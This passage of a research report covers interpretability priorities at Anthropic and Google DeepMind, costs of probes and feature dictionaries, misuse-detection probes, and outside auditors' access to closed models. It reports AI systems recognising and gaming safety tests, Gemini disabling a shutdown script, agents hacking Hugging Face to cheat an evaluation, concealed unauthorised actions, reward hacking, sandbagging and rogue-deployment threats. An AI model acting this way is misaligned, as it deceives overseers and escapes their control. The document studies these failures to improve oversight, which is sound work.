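This preference predates the fast tools, however. Blum and colleagues surveyed 20 interpretability methods and chose ten to represent them. Six of the ten read or write only at the point just after the MLP, and just one uses attention scores. Several of these methods date from 2023 to 2025, when researchers mostly worked with slower libraries that could show them almost anything in the model.

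## Why Anthropic and Google DeepMind changed their interpretability priorities

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both publicly turned away from the research programme that their feature dictionaries served, DeepMind's in December 2025 and Anthropic's a year later. Their reasons are a good test of whether expense decides which interpretability research gets done, because expense should matter least at these two companies. Each holds the weights of its own frontier models, employs engineers who can run them, and has trained some of the largest feature dictionaries.

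### Two announcements a year apart

The DeepMind team used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, recovering the procedure a model follows in enough detail for a person to check it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, written by eight team members, describes the approach that replaced this. The team now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, such as models that behave better when they suspect they are being tested. It picks a measurable version of the problem on a current model, called a proxy task, and tries the simplest methods first: changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, training a probe, or steering. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team tries to find out within two weeks whether an idea is worth pursuing.

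Anthropic's team had a similar long-term aim, which Lindsey describes as fully understanding a model's mechanisms by splitting the model into interpretable parts and working out how they interact. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It traces unwanted behaviour to its causes and looks for signs of misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. It also continues some basic science on how models think and generalise.

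Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, but it gives extra weight to the next two to five years in case artificial general intelligence arrives by then.

Several of these people had recently helped write the field's research agenda. Lindsey, Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Bilal Chughtai all co-wrote the list of open problems that Sharkey and colleagues published in January 2025. Nanda, Conmy and Chughtai signed DeepMind's post eleven months later.

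### Results: SAEs against simpler methods

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, mostly trying to lower their reconstruction error at a given sparsity. The engineering went well, even when the team scaled the method up to frontier models, but nobody knew how useful a lower error was. Nanda says in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he learned little in the first half of that year.

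The team learned more when it tested SAEs on specific tasks, such as classification. An ordinary probe may rely on an incidental pattern in its training data, such as the tone of the harmful examples. Restricting a probe to a few interpretable features should prevent this, so the team predicted that such a probe would work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

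Both the post and the talk dwell on a comparison from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour before release, the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. Lindsey's team took the difference between the model's activations for a prompt about being in a test and a prompt about talking to a real user. Subtracting this difference while the model ran raised the rate to roughly 8%. SAEs did no better than this vector, despite years of work aimed partly at finding cleaner directions for concepts.

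Nanda thinks the usefulness of SAEs depends on what the researcher already knows. If researchers have a concept in mind and want to detect or change it, probes and steering vectors work better than SAEs. If they don't know what is going on inside the model, SAEs are a good way to find possible explanations. For example, researchers studying hallucinations with SAEs came across features that fire when a model recognises a person or place it knows facts about. Steering with those features could make the model invent an answer or say that it didn't know.

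These judgements come from people explaining their own decision, but Goodfire's staff reported much the same about their own probes.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also lists obstacles to the larger goal. The errors in feature dictionaries show no sign of going away. When a researcher switches off one component of a model, later components compensate, so the experiment underestimates the first one's effect. Most interpretability methods explain a single forward pass, but a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens, with random sampling at each step. An attribution graph covers one token, so at three hours per graph, a person would need about 15 years of full-time work to read the graphs for a 10,000-token answer.

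### Urgency: quieter models and real incidents

Reading the reasoning a model writes out is an easy way to supervise it, but Lindsey expects this to become less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models write out less of the relevant computation, researchers will have to look for it in the activations.

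Interpretability researchers also investigate incidents. Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey's team now spends a good deal of its effort on such cases, including one that arose during cyber testing by AISI. Investigators often need to know within weeks what a model was representing when it acted. A full account of the model's mechanisms, if one were ever produced, would come too late.

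The DeepMind team, writing a year earlier, put more weight on new research opportunities. Models had begun to show scheming, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the developer didn't intend). Researchers could now study these behaviours directly, whereas before they had to guess what future models might do.

### How much weight the teams give to cost

DeepMind's team mentions cost several times, but never as a main reason. The clearest case is an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished solving maths problems in a terminal. The team wanted to know whether Gemini was protecting itself. White-box methods were "expensive" to apply to a frontier model, so the researchers began by reading its written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they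 added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini complied every time, and they ended the investigation.

The team first tried the method that needed the fewest resources, and it worked. But that method depends on the model writing down what it is doing. If the model had reasoned without writing anything down, the team might have had to use more resource-intensive methods or leave the question open.

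The post also says briefly that simple techniques need less compute and infrastructure, which helps researchers outside the large companies. It adds that methods for building models that are interpretable from the start show no sign of becoming cheap enough for frontier models, and that SAEs did not seem useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in them.

That last remark is the closest the team came to objecting to the resources required, but it compared them with the benefit, and the team's complaint was mainly about the benefit. The team had already built the pipelines, and it released Gemma Scope 2 in the same month as the post. The post even recommends attribution graphs as a standard tool for anyone who already has trained CLTs and can produce the graphs easily. Infrastructure that required fewer resources would therefore probably lead the team to use such tools more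 often, but it's doubtful that it would have kept SAE research a priority.

Lindsey's points about silent reasoning and incidents explain why the research is needed, not how much engineering it requires. The new agenda may well require more engineering than the old one, since a monitor that reads activations has to work during training and deployment as well as in experiments. Anthropic called infrastructure a bottleneck in an advert in March 2026, while this change was under way, so engineers seem to have been scarce there under the new priorities too.

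### What the methods cost on one model

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. On one layer of Llama 3.1 405B, that takes 16,384 multiplications per token. The model itself does about 405 billion, one per weight, so the probe's share is

**16,384 / 405,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000004%**

or one part in 25 million. A probe on every one of the 126 layers would still add only about 0.0005%. In practice, getting at the activation costs far more than the probe's arithmetic, though the best tools keep the total to a few percent.

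Training data for a probe is also cheap. Running 10,000 labelled texts of 500 tokens each through the model takes about three H100 hours, or $8 at the rental price used for Gemma Scope, and storing one vector per text takes 330 MB. Processing the 8 billion tokens that an SAE might need would cost about $13,400. The labels may well be the most expensive part of the probe, particularly for a concept like deception, where people disagree about which examples count.

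DeepMind's team largely moved to methods like this one, as both teams presumably would have if they had changed direction to save money. Anthropic's team also uses steering and probes, but one of its main new methods is more expensive than an SAE.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes two language models, both built from copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and describes it in ordinary English. The second produces a reconstruction of the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the first model when the reconstruction is accurate, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

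Without preparation, the first model writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as an input. Anthropic therefore first trains both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. After this step, the pair usually explains 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raises that to between 60% and 80%.

Anthropic hasn't published the computing resources required, but the design is enough to estimate them for Llama 3.1 405B. The table assumes that both models train all their weights, at 16 bytes per weight, and that the second model uses the first two thirds of the layers. It also assumes that a description is 150 tokens long. The CLT has the same proportions as the one Google DeepMind trained for Gemma 3 1B.

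| Method | Weights to train | H100s needed to hold them in training | Extra arithmetic for each token examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 16,384 | Under 1 | 0.000004% |
| SAE with 1 million features, one layer | 34 billion | 7 | 4% |
| Natural language autoencoder, one layer | 675 billion | 135 | 15,000% |
| CLT, all layers | 38 trillion | 7,500 | 150% |

Describing one activation in words takes about as much arithmetic as having the model write 150 more tokens. This is practical for a few hundred tokens in a suspicious transcript, though not for every token a chatbot writes. But an investigator can read the descriptions directly, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces a list of features that a person or another model must first interpret.

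Some of Anthropic's new work takes little compute. Anthropic's October *Circuits Updates* (2026) covers an improved Jacobian lens, which uses gradients to estimate how a change at one layer affects the model's eventual output. This produces one matrix per layer, which turns an activation into a list of related words. On Llama 3.1 405B, reading one layer this way would add about 0.6% to the arithmetic for each token, mostly to score every word in the vocabulary.

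Anthropic's team hasn't given up SAEs either. Its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* calls them a "valuable tool" and describes a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation. The May 2026 *Circuits Updates* reports on how to predict which features will steer a model. Anthropic seems to choose more or less resource-intensive methods depending on the job.

### Probes on live traffic

A company that wants to catch misuse has to check every conversation, so a small difference in cost per token adds up to a lot of money. The usual alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads the conversation. If Llama 3.1 8B checked everything that the 405B model read and wrote, it would add about 2% to the computation, which is half a million times as much as a probe would add. The 70B model would add 17%.

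Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in 2025, were separate models that screened inputs and outputs for help with dangerous weapons and similar harms. They added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, describes a two-stage design that uses less compute. A light classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more compute. The system also combines the separate classifiers with linear probes on Claude's activations. The complete system used a fortieth of the compute of a single large classifier that reads every exchange, and it refused 0.05% of production traffic.

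The two-stage design accounts for much of a saving like this. Suppose the second classifier uses 20% as much compute as the main model, and the first stage sends it 5% of exchanges. The second stage then adds an average of 1% to the main model's compute. A probe makes a good first stage because it uses almost no extra compute. Some false alarms are acceptable because the second stage will catch them, but the probe must miss few real attacks, since nothing else checks the exchanges it doesn't flag.

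Google uses probes on Gemini to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes that worked on short inputs often failed on long ones. One likely reason is that averaging dilutes the signal. If 20 suspicious tokens sit in a 100,000-token document, they make up 0.02% of the average. A probe that uses the highest scores instead avoids this. The team also had to train the probes on varied data to handle long conversations and deliberate attempts to evade them. Like Anthropic, it got the best accuracy for little compute by pairing probes with a language model.

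Both companies still use the second model, but probes let them run it less often. This is a narrow success for interpretability, because the developers know in advance what they want to detect and can collect examples of it. Nanda expects simple methods to do best in that situation.

Others are extending probes to behaviour that is harder to label. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and probes that detect it in real time. It opens with a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to learn how to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire sells this kind of monitoring, so results from a developer using such probes in its own training would be more convincing.

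### What the two teams have that others lack

Headcounts are available only for the field as a whole. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability at the end of 2025. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates 100 to 200 for the older approach. The categories overlap, since Lee Sharkey appears in both, but most of the field was apparently still doing the kind of work DeepMind's team had just left. Author lists give a rough idea of scale inside the companies. Eight people signed DeepMind's post, and 20 worked on Anthropic's natural language autoencoders.

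Early access to models may matter more than the number of researchers. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* attributes part of the success of Lindsey's team to being among the first to examine the internals of each new frontier model, and to having transcripts from reinforcement learning. Researchers can explore material that few people have studied without much of a plan and still find something. DeepMind's team explored training transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro in this way and found some evaluation awareness, as well as the model writing "My trust in reality is fading". An outside group would not have had those transcripts, even with better software and more GPUs.

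Both companies also use this work when deciding whether a model is ready for release. DeepMind's findings went into the Gemini 3 Pro safety report. *Natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic's summary of the method, describes it as part of Claude's pre-release safety tests. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not.

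AI agents now do some of the investigating. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an agent to find out what was wrong with a model that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned. Agents that could use the autoencoder found the root cause more often than those with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the data that caused it. At DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues searched for better probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system that writes programs and improves them by trial and error, and early results were positive. Agents like these could ease the shortage of engineers that Anthropic reports, but they may worsen the shortage of compute because their experiments also need GPUs.

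### Whether long-term reverse engineering is still worth its price

In September 2025, before either announcement, Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He reported that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". The DeepMind post is milder. It calls ambitious work one bet among several and leaves open the possibility that it would succeed with more time and investment.

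Some commenters on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thought even this conceded too much. One argued that nobody can predict the use of the most important discoveries, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin limiting themselves to plans that would work within ten years. Others replied that nearly all progress is incremental and that modest methods can reduce risk considerably. The first argument is hard to test. It gives a reason for someone to do open-ended research, but not for choosing any particular method, such as training a trillion-weight dictionary.

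*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people judge interpretability against black-box methods that have none of its overhead. The research that survives is then whatever beats prompting on some task in the short term, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

This argument has some merit because the cost of a dictionary is mostly fixed. Using the $10,000 CLT for Gemma 2 9B in only one investigation would be very expensive compared with reading the model's reasoning for free. Spread over a thousand investigations, the training would cost $10 each, far less than the researchers' time spent on the graphs. A team that compares methods one project at a time will therefore tend to undervalue such tools. But the dictionary has to stay useful long enough to spread the cost, and a company that replaces its models every few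 months has to train a new one each time.

Researchers can also use resource-intensive methods to check the results of less demanding or more convenient ones. Natural language autoencoders sometimes produce fabricated details. For example, the output for a text about a royal dynasty may include a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked each of their case studies with independent methods, including steering and attribution graphs.

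One of these cases was a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Anthropic's earlier circuit research had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", before it begins the second line. When the team tried the same prompt on Opus 4.6, the autoencoder's description at the end of the first line also mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. When the steering was strong enough, the model switched to a rhyme like "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The researchers knew where to look and what a correct answer would look like because of the earlier, slower work on the smaller model.

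## What outside auditors of closed models ask for and what they get

Anthropic and Google DeepMind examine the internals of their own models before release and sometimes find things that the models' answers don't reveal. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its answers. Outside organisations also test these companies' models, but usually by sending prompts and reading the replies. Many have asked for deeper access. Developers that refuse may do so because of infrastructure limits or secrecy.

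### What researchers said they needed in 2023

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, set out to find the minimum access that safety researchers need. They read 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers. They collected papers published since 2020 by five organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and added papers that cited them. This method favours research by companies, and in 32 of the papers the researchers studied a model they or their organisation had built.

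The table's third column counts papers that used only an API, which lets programs send prompts to a model and receive its output. Fine-tuning, in the last column, means training a finished model further on a small set of examples.

| Type of research | Papers | API only | Access that researchers used or asked for most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 19 | 0 | Fine-tuning, related models of different sizes, details of training |
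| Evaluation | 15 | 5 | Large numbers of outputs, related models, some fine-tuning |
| Interpretability | 25 | 0 | Reading and changing activations and weights |
| Robustness | 7 | 1 | Token probabilities, gradients, fine-tuning |

Seven interviewees, all at universities, said access often decided whether a project went ahead. Eight complained that APIs gave too little information about the underlying models. Researchers couldn't always tell which version they were using or how the company had trained it. One writer had explained a model's odd behaviour as an effect of training on human feedback, then learned from several sources that the model had never been trained that way. Researchers also wanted token probabilities, more flexible fine-tuning, and continued access to old versions so that others could repeat their experiments.

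Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build research APIs with these features but left out access to activations and weights. They wrote that internals are sensitive and that the methods using them were immature. They also thought that interpretability research was not yet limited by access to large models, because most researchers were still studying tiny ones. One interviewee said that no technique was mature enough to be "computationally doable for the largest models".

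That reason has since weakened, because AISI can use vLLM-Lens to run probes on a trillion-parameter open-weight model in minutes. But the internals of closed models are as sensitive as they were in 2023.

### Levels of access

Three later works sort access into levels. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report from the British think tank RUSI, adopts the same three levels and adds more detail.

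| What the auditor gets | What it allows | Term in Casper and colleagues | Level in the 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Ordinary tests and hand-written attacks | Black-box | AL1 |
| Token probabilities | Measuring how likely a rare answer is | Grey-box | AL2 |
| Fine-tuning | Looking for abilities that safety training has hidden | White-box | AL2 |
| Activations | Probes, steering and feature dictionaries | White-box, or grey-box if limited | AL3, or AL2 for a selection |
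| Gradients | Calculating which changes to an input would cause a failure | White-box | AL3 |
| Weights | All of these, on the auditor's own machines | White-box | AL3 in the RUSI report |

The classifications differ most on fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues put it at AL2 because OpenAI has offered it to outsiders before, so their levels partly reflect what companies already allow. Each level also specifies what information the auditor gets and how much time. At AL1 the auditor gets the instructions the developer gives the model, a version without refusal training, and at least 20 working days. At AL3 the auditor also gets full internal test reports and transcripts, and more than 20 days.

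Token probabilities can save auditors a lot of work. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An auditor who can only collect answers needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. An auditor with token probabilities can run the answer through the model once and multiply the probabilities of its tokens to get the probability of that exact wording.

An auditor can use every method above the table's last row without holding the weights. Casper and colleagues call access "de facto white-box" when auditors can run whatever they like on a model but can't copy it. Most of the debate is about this kind of access.

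### The case for opening the model

The argument of Casper and colleagues has roughly five steps:

1. A serious audit has to look for a model's worst behaviour as well as its typical behaviour.
2. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they will miss some rare failures.
3. Methods that use a model's internals can find some of these failures, or give evidence that they are absent.
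4. Developers can allow these methods without letting the weights leave their servers.
5. When the stakes are high, auditors should therefore have this access.

Auditors can't try every input. Suppose a model has been trained with a backdoor that makes it misbehave only when a certain three-token phrase appears. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible phrases, and checking all of them at a million a day would take about 2.7 million years. Gradients can shorten a search like this by indicating which changes to the input bring the model closer to failure, but they don't guarantee that the auditor will find the trigger.

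Auditors can also run latent-space attacks, in which they change the model's activations directly and look for changes that produce harmful behaviour. If only large changes do so, the model is probably hard to provoke with ordinary inputs too. Casper and colleagues cite evidence for this from image models. However, the method can raise false alarms, because an auditor may create activations that no real input would produce.

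Their best example of evidence that a failure is absent concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might worry that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. Comparing answers can reveal such differences but can't rule them out. If a probe can't tell from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model is less likely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This isn't proof, because the model might store the information in a form that the probe can't detect. A successful probe wouldn't prove that the model adjusts its answers either, because a model may represent a user's politics without acting on it.

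Fine-tuning is the most practical of these tests. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* cites several studies which found that training on a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo a model's safety training. An auditor who can fine-tune a model this way learns what it could do if someone stole it or got around its refusals.

Casper and colleagues add that a weak audit can be worse than none if it makes regulators and the public trust a dangerous system. They also feared that early reliance on black-box audits would make them the norm. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates models from outside and would benefit from better access. Their evidence comes largely from models whose internals outsiders could already inspect. Charnock and colleagues, writing two years later, likewise cite research on open models to support the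 claim that white-box methods find harmful behaviour and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests).

### Leaks and trade secrets

Developers' most obvious worry is theft. Bucknall and Trager note that someone with comprehensive access to activations can at least approximate the weights "without significant difficulty". Hurel and colleagues, who consulted 39 experts, list seven types of security risk, including theft of the model, stolen login details, and access that continues after an evaluation ends.

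Even token probabilities can reveal a model's width, the number of dimensions in the vectors it uses internally. A transformer's last step is a linear map from one of these vectors to a score for every token in the vocabulary, so the number of linearly independent sets of scores can't exceed the width. Someone who collected 20,000 complete sets of scores from Llama 3.1 405B would find that at most 16,384 were linearly independent, and could infer the width from that. Meta has published this number, but most developers of closed models don't publish theirs.

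In reply, Casper and colleagues point to technical, physical and legal safeguards. Auditors can send their tests to the developer's servers, work at its offices, or sign contracts with penalties for leaks. Other industries already manage this. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly hire from one another. Charnock and colleagues are a little more cautious, because an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how between them.

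None of these works estimates how often leaks would happen or what the safeguards would cost. They make a good case that a company could admit auditors fairly safely, but not that it could do so right away. Part of the obstacle is engineering. Apollo Research concedes in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, that secure access "requires deliberate infrastructure to be established today" and that researchers still have to work out the details.

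Better software would not remove every limit on auditors' access. A thorough audit may uncover weak performance, careless risk management or something that leads to a lawsuit, and Casper and colleagues think these possibilities give developers strong reasons to limit access unless the law requires it.

### Whether good behavioural tests would be enough

One could accept that white-box access is safe and still doubt that it is worth the trouble. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry fewer risks, and record how the system behaves instead of what its internals suggest it might do. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more. Google DeepMind's investigation of why Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script supports the doubt about white-box access, since the team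 explained the behavior using prompts and the model's written reasoning.

This defence of black-box tests assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use, but recent models often recognise tests. Apollo Research and OpenAI studied how this recognition affects the behaviour of OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers removed remarks about being in a test from the model's written reasoning, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

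This is good evidence that tests can make a model look safer than it is, but it doesn't show that auditors need activations, because the team edited text. A developer could allow the same experiment without exposing any of the model's internals except its raw reasoning.

Activations matter more if a model recognises a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Mythos Preview with probes and a tool that describes activations in words. Anthropic found unspoken awareness of testing in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% where the model mentioned it. If the tools were right, an auditor who read only the written reasoning would have missed most cases of test awareness. But such tools make mistakes, and an outsider can't check the 6.5% without similar access.

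Apollo Research also argues that a developer can train a model to hide a bad intention from its answers more easily than from its activations. That is plausible, but the evidence so far comes from a few models and mostly from the companies that made them. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) compares black-box testing to biology without a microscope. The comparison is fair, but tools for examining a model's internals can also mislead, as early microscopes sometimes did.

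### Whether auditors could use the access

Few outside organisations have experience with the internals of very large models. Even testing their behaviour is difficult. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about the science of evaluation and the independence of evaluators.

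Some methods would fit into a short audit, such as training a probe, which takes only a few hours of GPU time even on a very large model. But training a feature dictionary and learning what its features mean would be hard to finish in a week. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat time as part of access. They point out that an auditor with only a few days can't make much use of extra information, and that new white-box methods would probably need more than 20 working days.

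Auditors can practise on open models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released the code for their natural language autoencoders, along with trained versions for popular open models, and AISI's researchers already practise on open-weight models. Casper and colleagues argue that outsiders will struggle to improve their methods if they never get to use them on the systems that matter. This is true of the last step, from open models to closed ones, but auditors can now learn to train probes without access to closed models.

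### Asking for the same access as employees

Apollo Research's May 2026 request is more specific than the earlier arguments. Apollo wants outside evaluators to see a model's raw written reasoning and activations, to fine-tune it, and to test versions with fewer safety measures. It also asks for "steerable endpoints", interfaces that let an evaluator turn down a model's awareness that it is being tested, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If a company's own evaluators use some form of access, Apollo wants outside evaluators to get an equivalent unless the company can show that they don't need it.

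This last rule, which Apollo Research calls access parity, makes it harder for a company to refuse access by saying it lacks the tools. Anthropic's staff have already steered these models, so the hooks exist. The company still has to agree to let outsiders use them and make that use secure. On its own, though, parity would reward a company that never examines its models' internals, because it would have nothing to share. The minimum list is meant to prevent this.

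By September 2026, Apollo Research was asking for evaluators who work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders usually test the final version of a model shortly before release, but some of the worst risks arise earlier, when a company uses a new model internally. It says the problem behind the Hugging Face incident began much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it.

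Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists what embedded evaluators would check. A developer should be able to show that training didn't reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried it during internal use, and that people would notice if it reasoned about trying. Activations could help with the tests and with detecting hidden reasoning. An evaluator would mainly need training records and logs to check the claims about training and internal use, so an auditor with full access to the model's internals could still be unable to verify those two.

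### What laws and codes require

The relevant EU text is the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), written by working groups whose chairs included Yoshua Bengio. The code is voluntary. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, or show this another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models, including by requesting access to them.

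According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies that sign the code must have independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk and give them adequate access. Examples of such access include activations, gradients, logits (the scores behind token probabilities) and written reasoning. There are exceptions if a model is comparably safe to one that has already passed, or if the company can't find qualified evaluators after a reasonable search.

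Readers disagree about how much access the code requires. Apollo Research takes the list of internals to describe what a company's own evaluators should have, and only "as appropriate". Charnock and colleagues think the code's minimum is black-box access with enough information and 20 working days. They associate access to activations with what the code calls "more innovative" practice, so on their reading a company could follow the code without ever letting outsiders read activations.

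Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to the news site Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Neither an audit nor a placement inside a company guarantees permission to read activations, so that access depends largely on the detailed terms and how officials apply them.

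The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026, promises outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A company could presumably keep that promise with black-box tests.

### What outsiders have seen

Most outside tests before a release have been short. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the dates below from companies' and evaluators' reports. METR measures what AI agents can do and what risks they pose, and SecureBio tests models for biological risks. The last column counts weekdays.

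| Model | Evaluator | Period | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | Most of the work in one week, early 2025 | About 5 |
| GPT-5 | METR | 10 July 2025 to first results on 1 August | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI | 22 September 2025 to release on 29 September | 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 4 November 2025 to first findings on 14 November | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April 2026 | 6 |

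All of these periods are shorter than the 20 working days in the EU code. A team with five days would have little time to build new white-box tests even if the company allowed such tests.

Companies have sometimes given auditors more than black-box access. OpenAI let Apollo Research's project edit o3's reasoning. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, several versions of the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, with details of their design, known weaknesses and scores. This let the two institutes look inside the safeguards, but it isn't the same as access to the main model's activations. In another case, OpenAI told METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings, which is much less informative than sharing the results.

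The broadest inspection publicly described in detail is a pilot METR ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw written reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used them and how each company monitored them. METR ran its own evaluations and concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It didn't think the agents could have made one very hard to shut down.

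To reach this conclusion, METR needed access to non-public models and information about how the companies worked. It didn't need to read activations, and its summary of what the companies provided doesn't mention them. METR's later *Progress Report* (2026) calls the access unprecedented, which is probably true for an outside body examining four competitors at once.

METR says openly that any company could leave the pilot without METR revealing it, and could have non-public details removed from the report. METR flagged those removals only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither firmly supported nor important to the assessment, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements.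 An auditor with white-box access would face the same pressures, and perhaps stronger ones, since the company would be granting a bigger favour.

Reports of outsiders reading a closed model's activations are very hard to find. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model, though they relied on public information and warned that companies may allow more in private. Four months later, Apollo Research argued for access to activations, but its examples of reading or steering them all came from Anthropic's work on its own models. A successful outside audit would have supported its argument better, so Apollo may not have known of one it could cite.

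In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, said they would welcome outside evaluators with the kind of access employees have. A letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton soon set out conditions for this access, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised the question of how to ensure the results would be useful.

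On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, for a first phase of embedded evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily. But he says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had pledged, and hopes they are a step towards it.

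Goodfire's presence is the most interesting part for interpretability because it has already built software to read and steer a trillion-weight model. It is one of the few outsiders that could make good use of activations from the first week, so a shortage of skilled auditors would not explain it getting only outputs and documents. If OpenAI does let Goodfire read activations, the two companies will have carried out the kind of pilot that Charnock and colleagues could not find.

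## A worked audit of a closed frontier model

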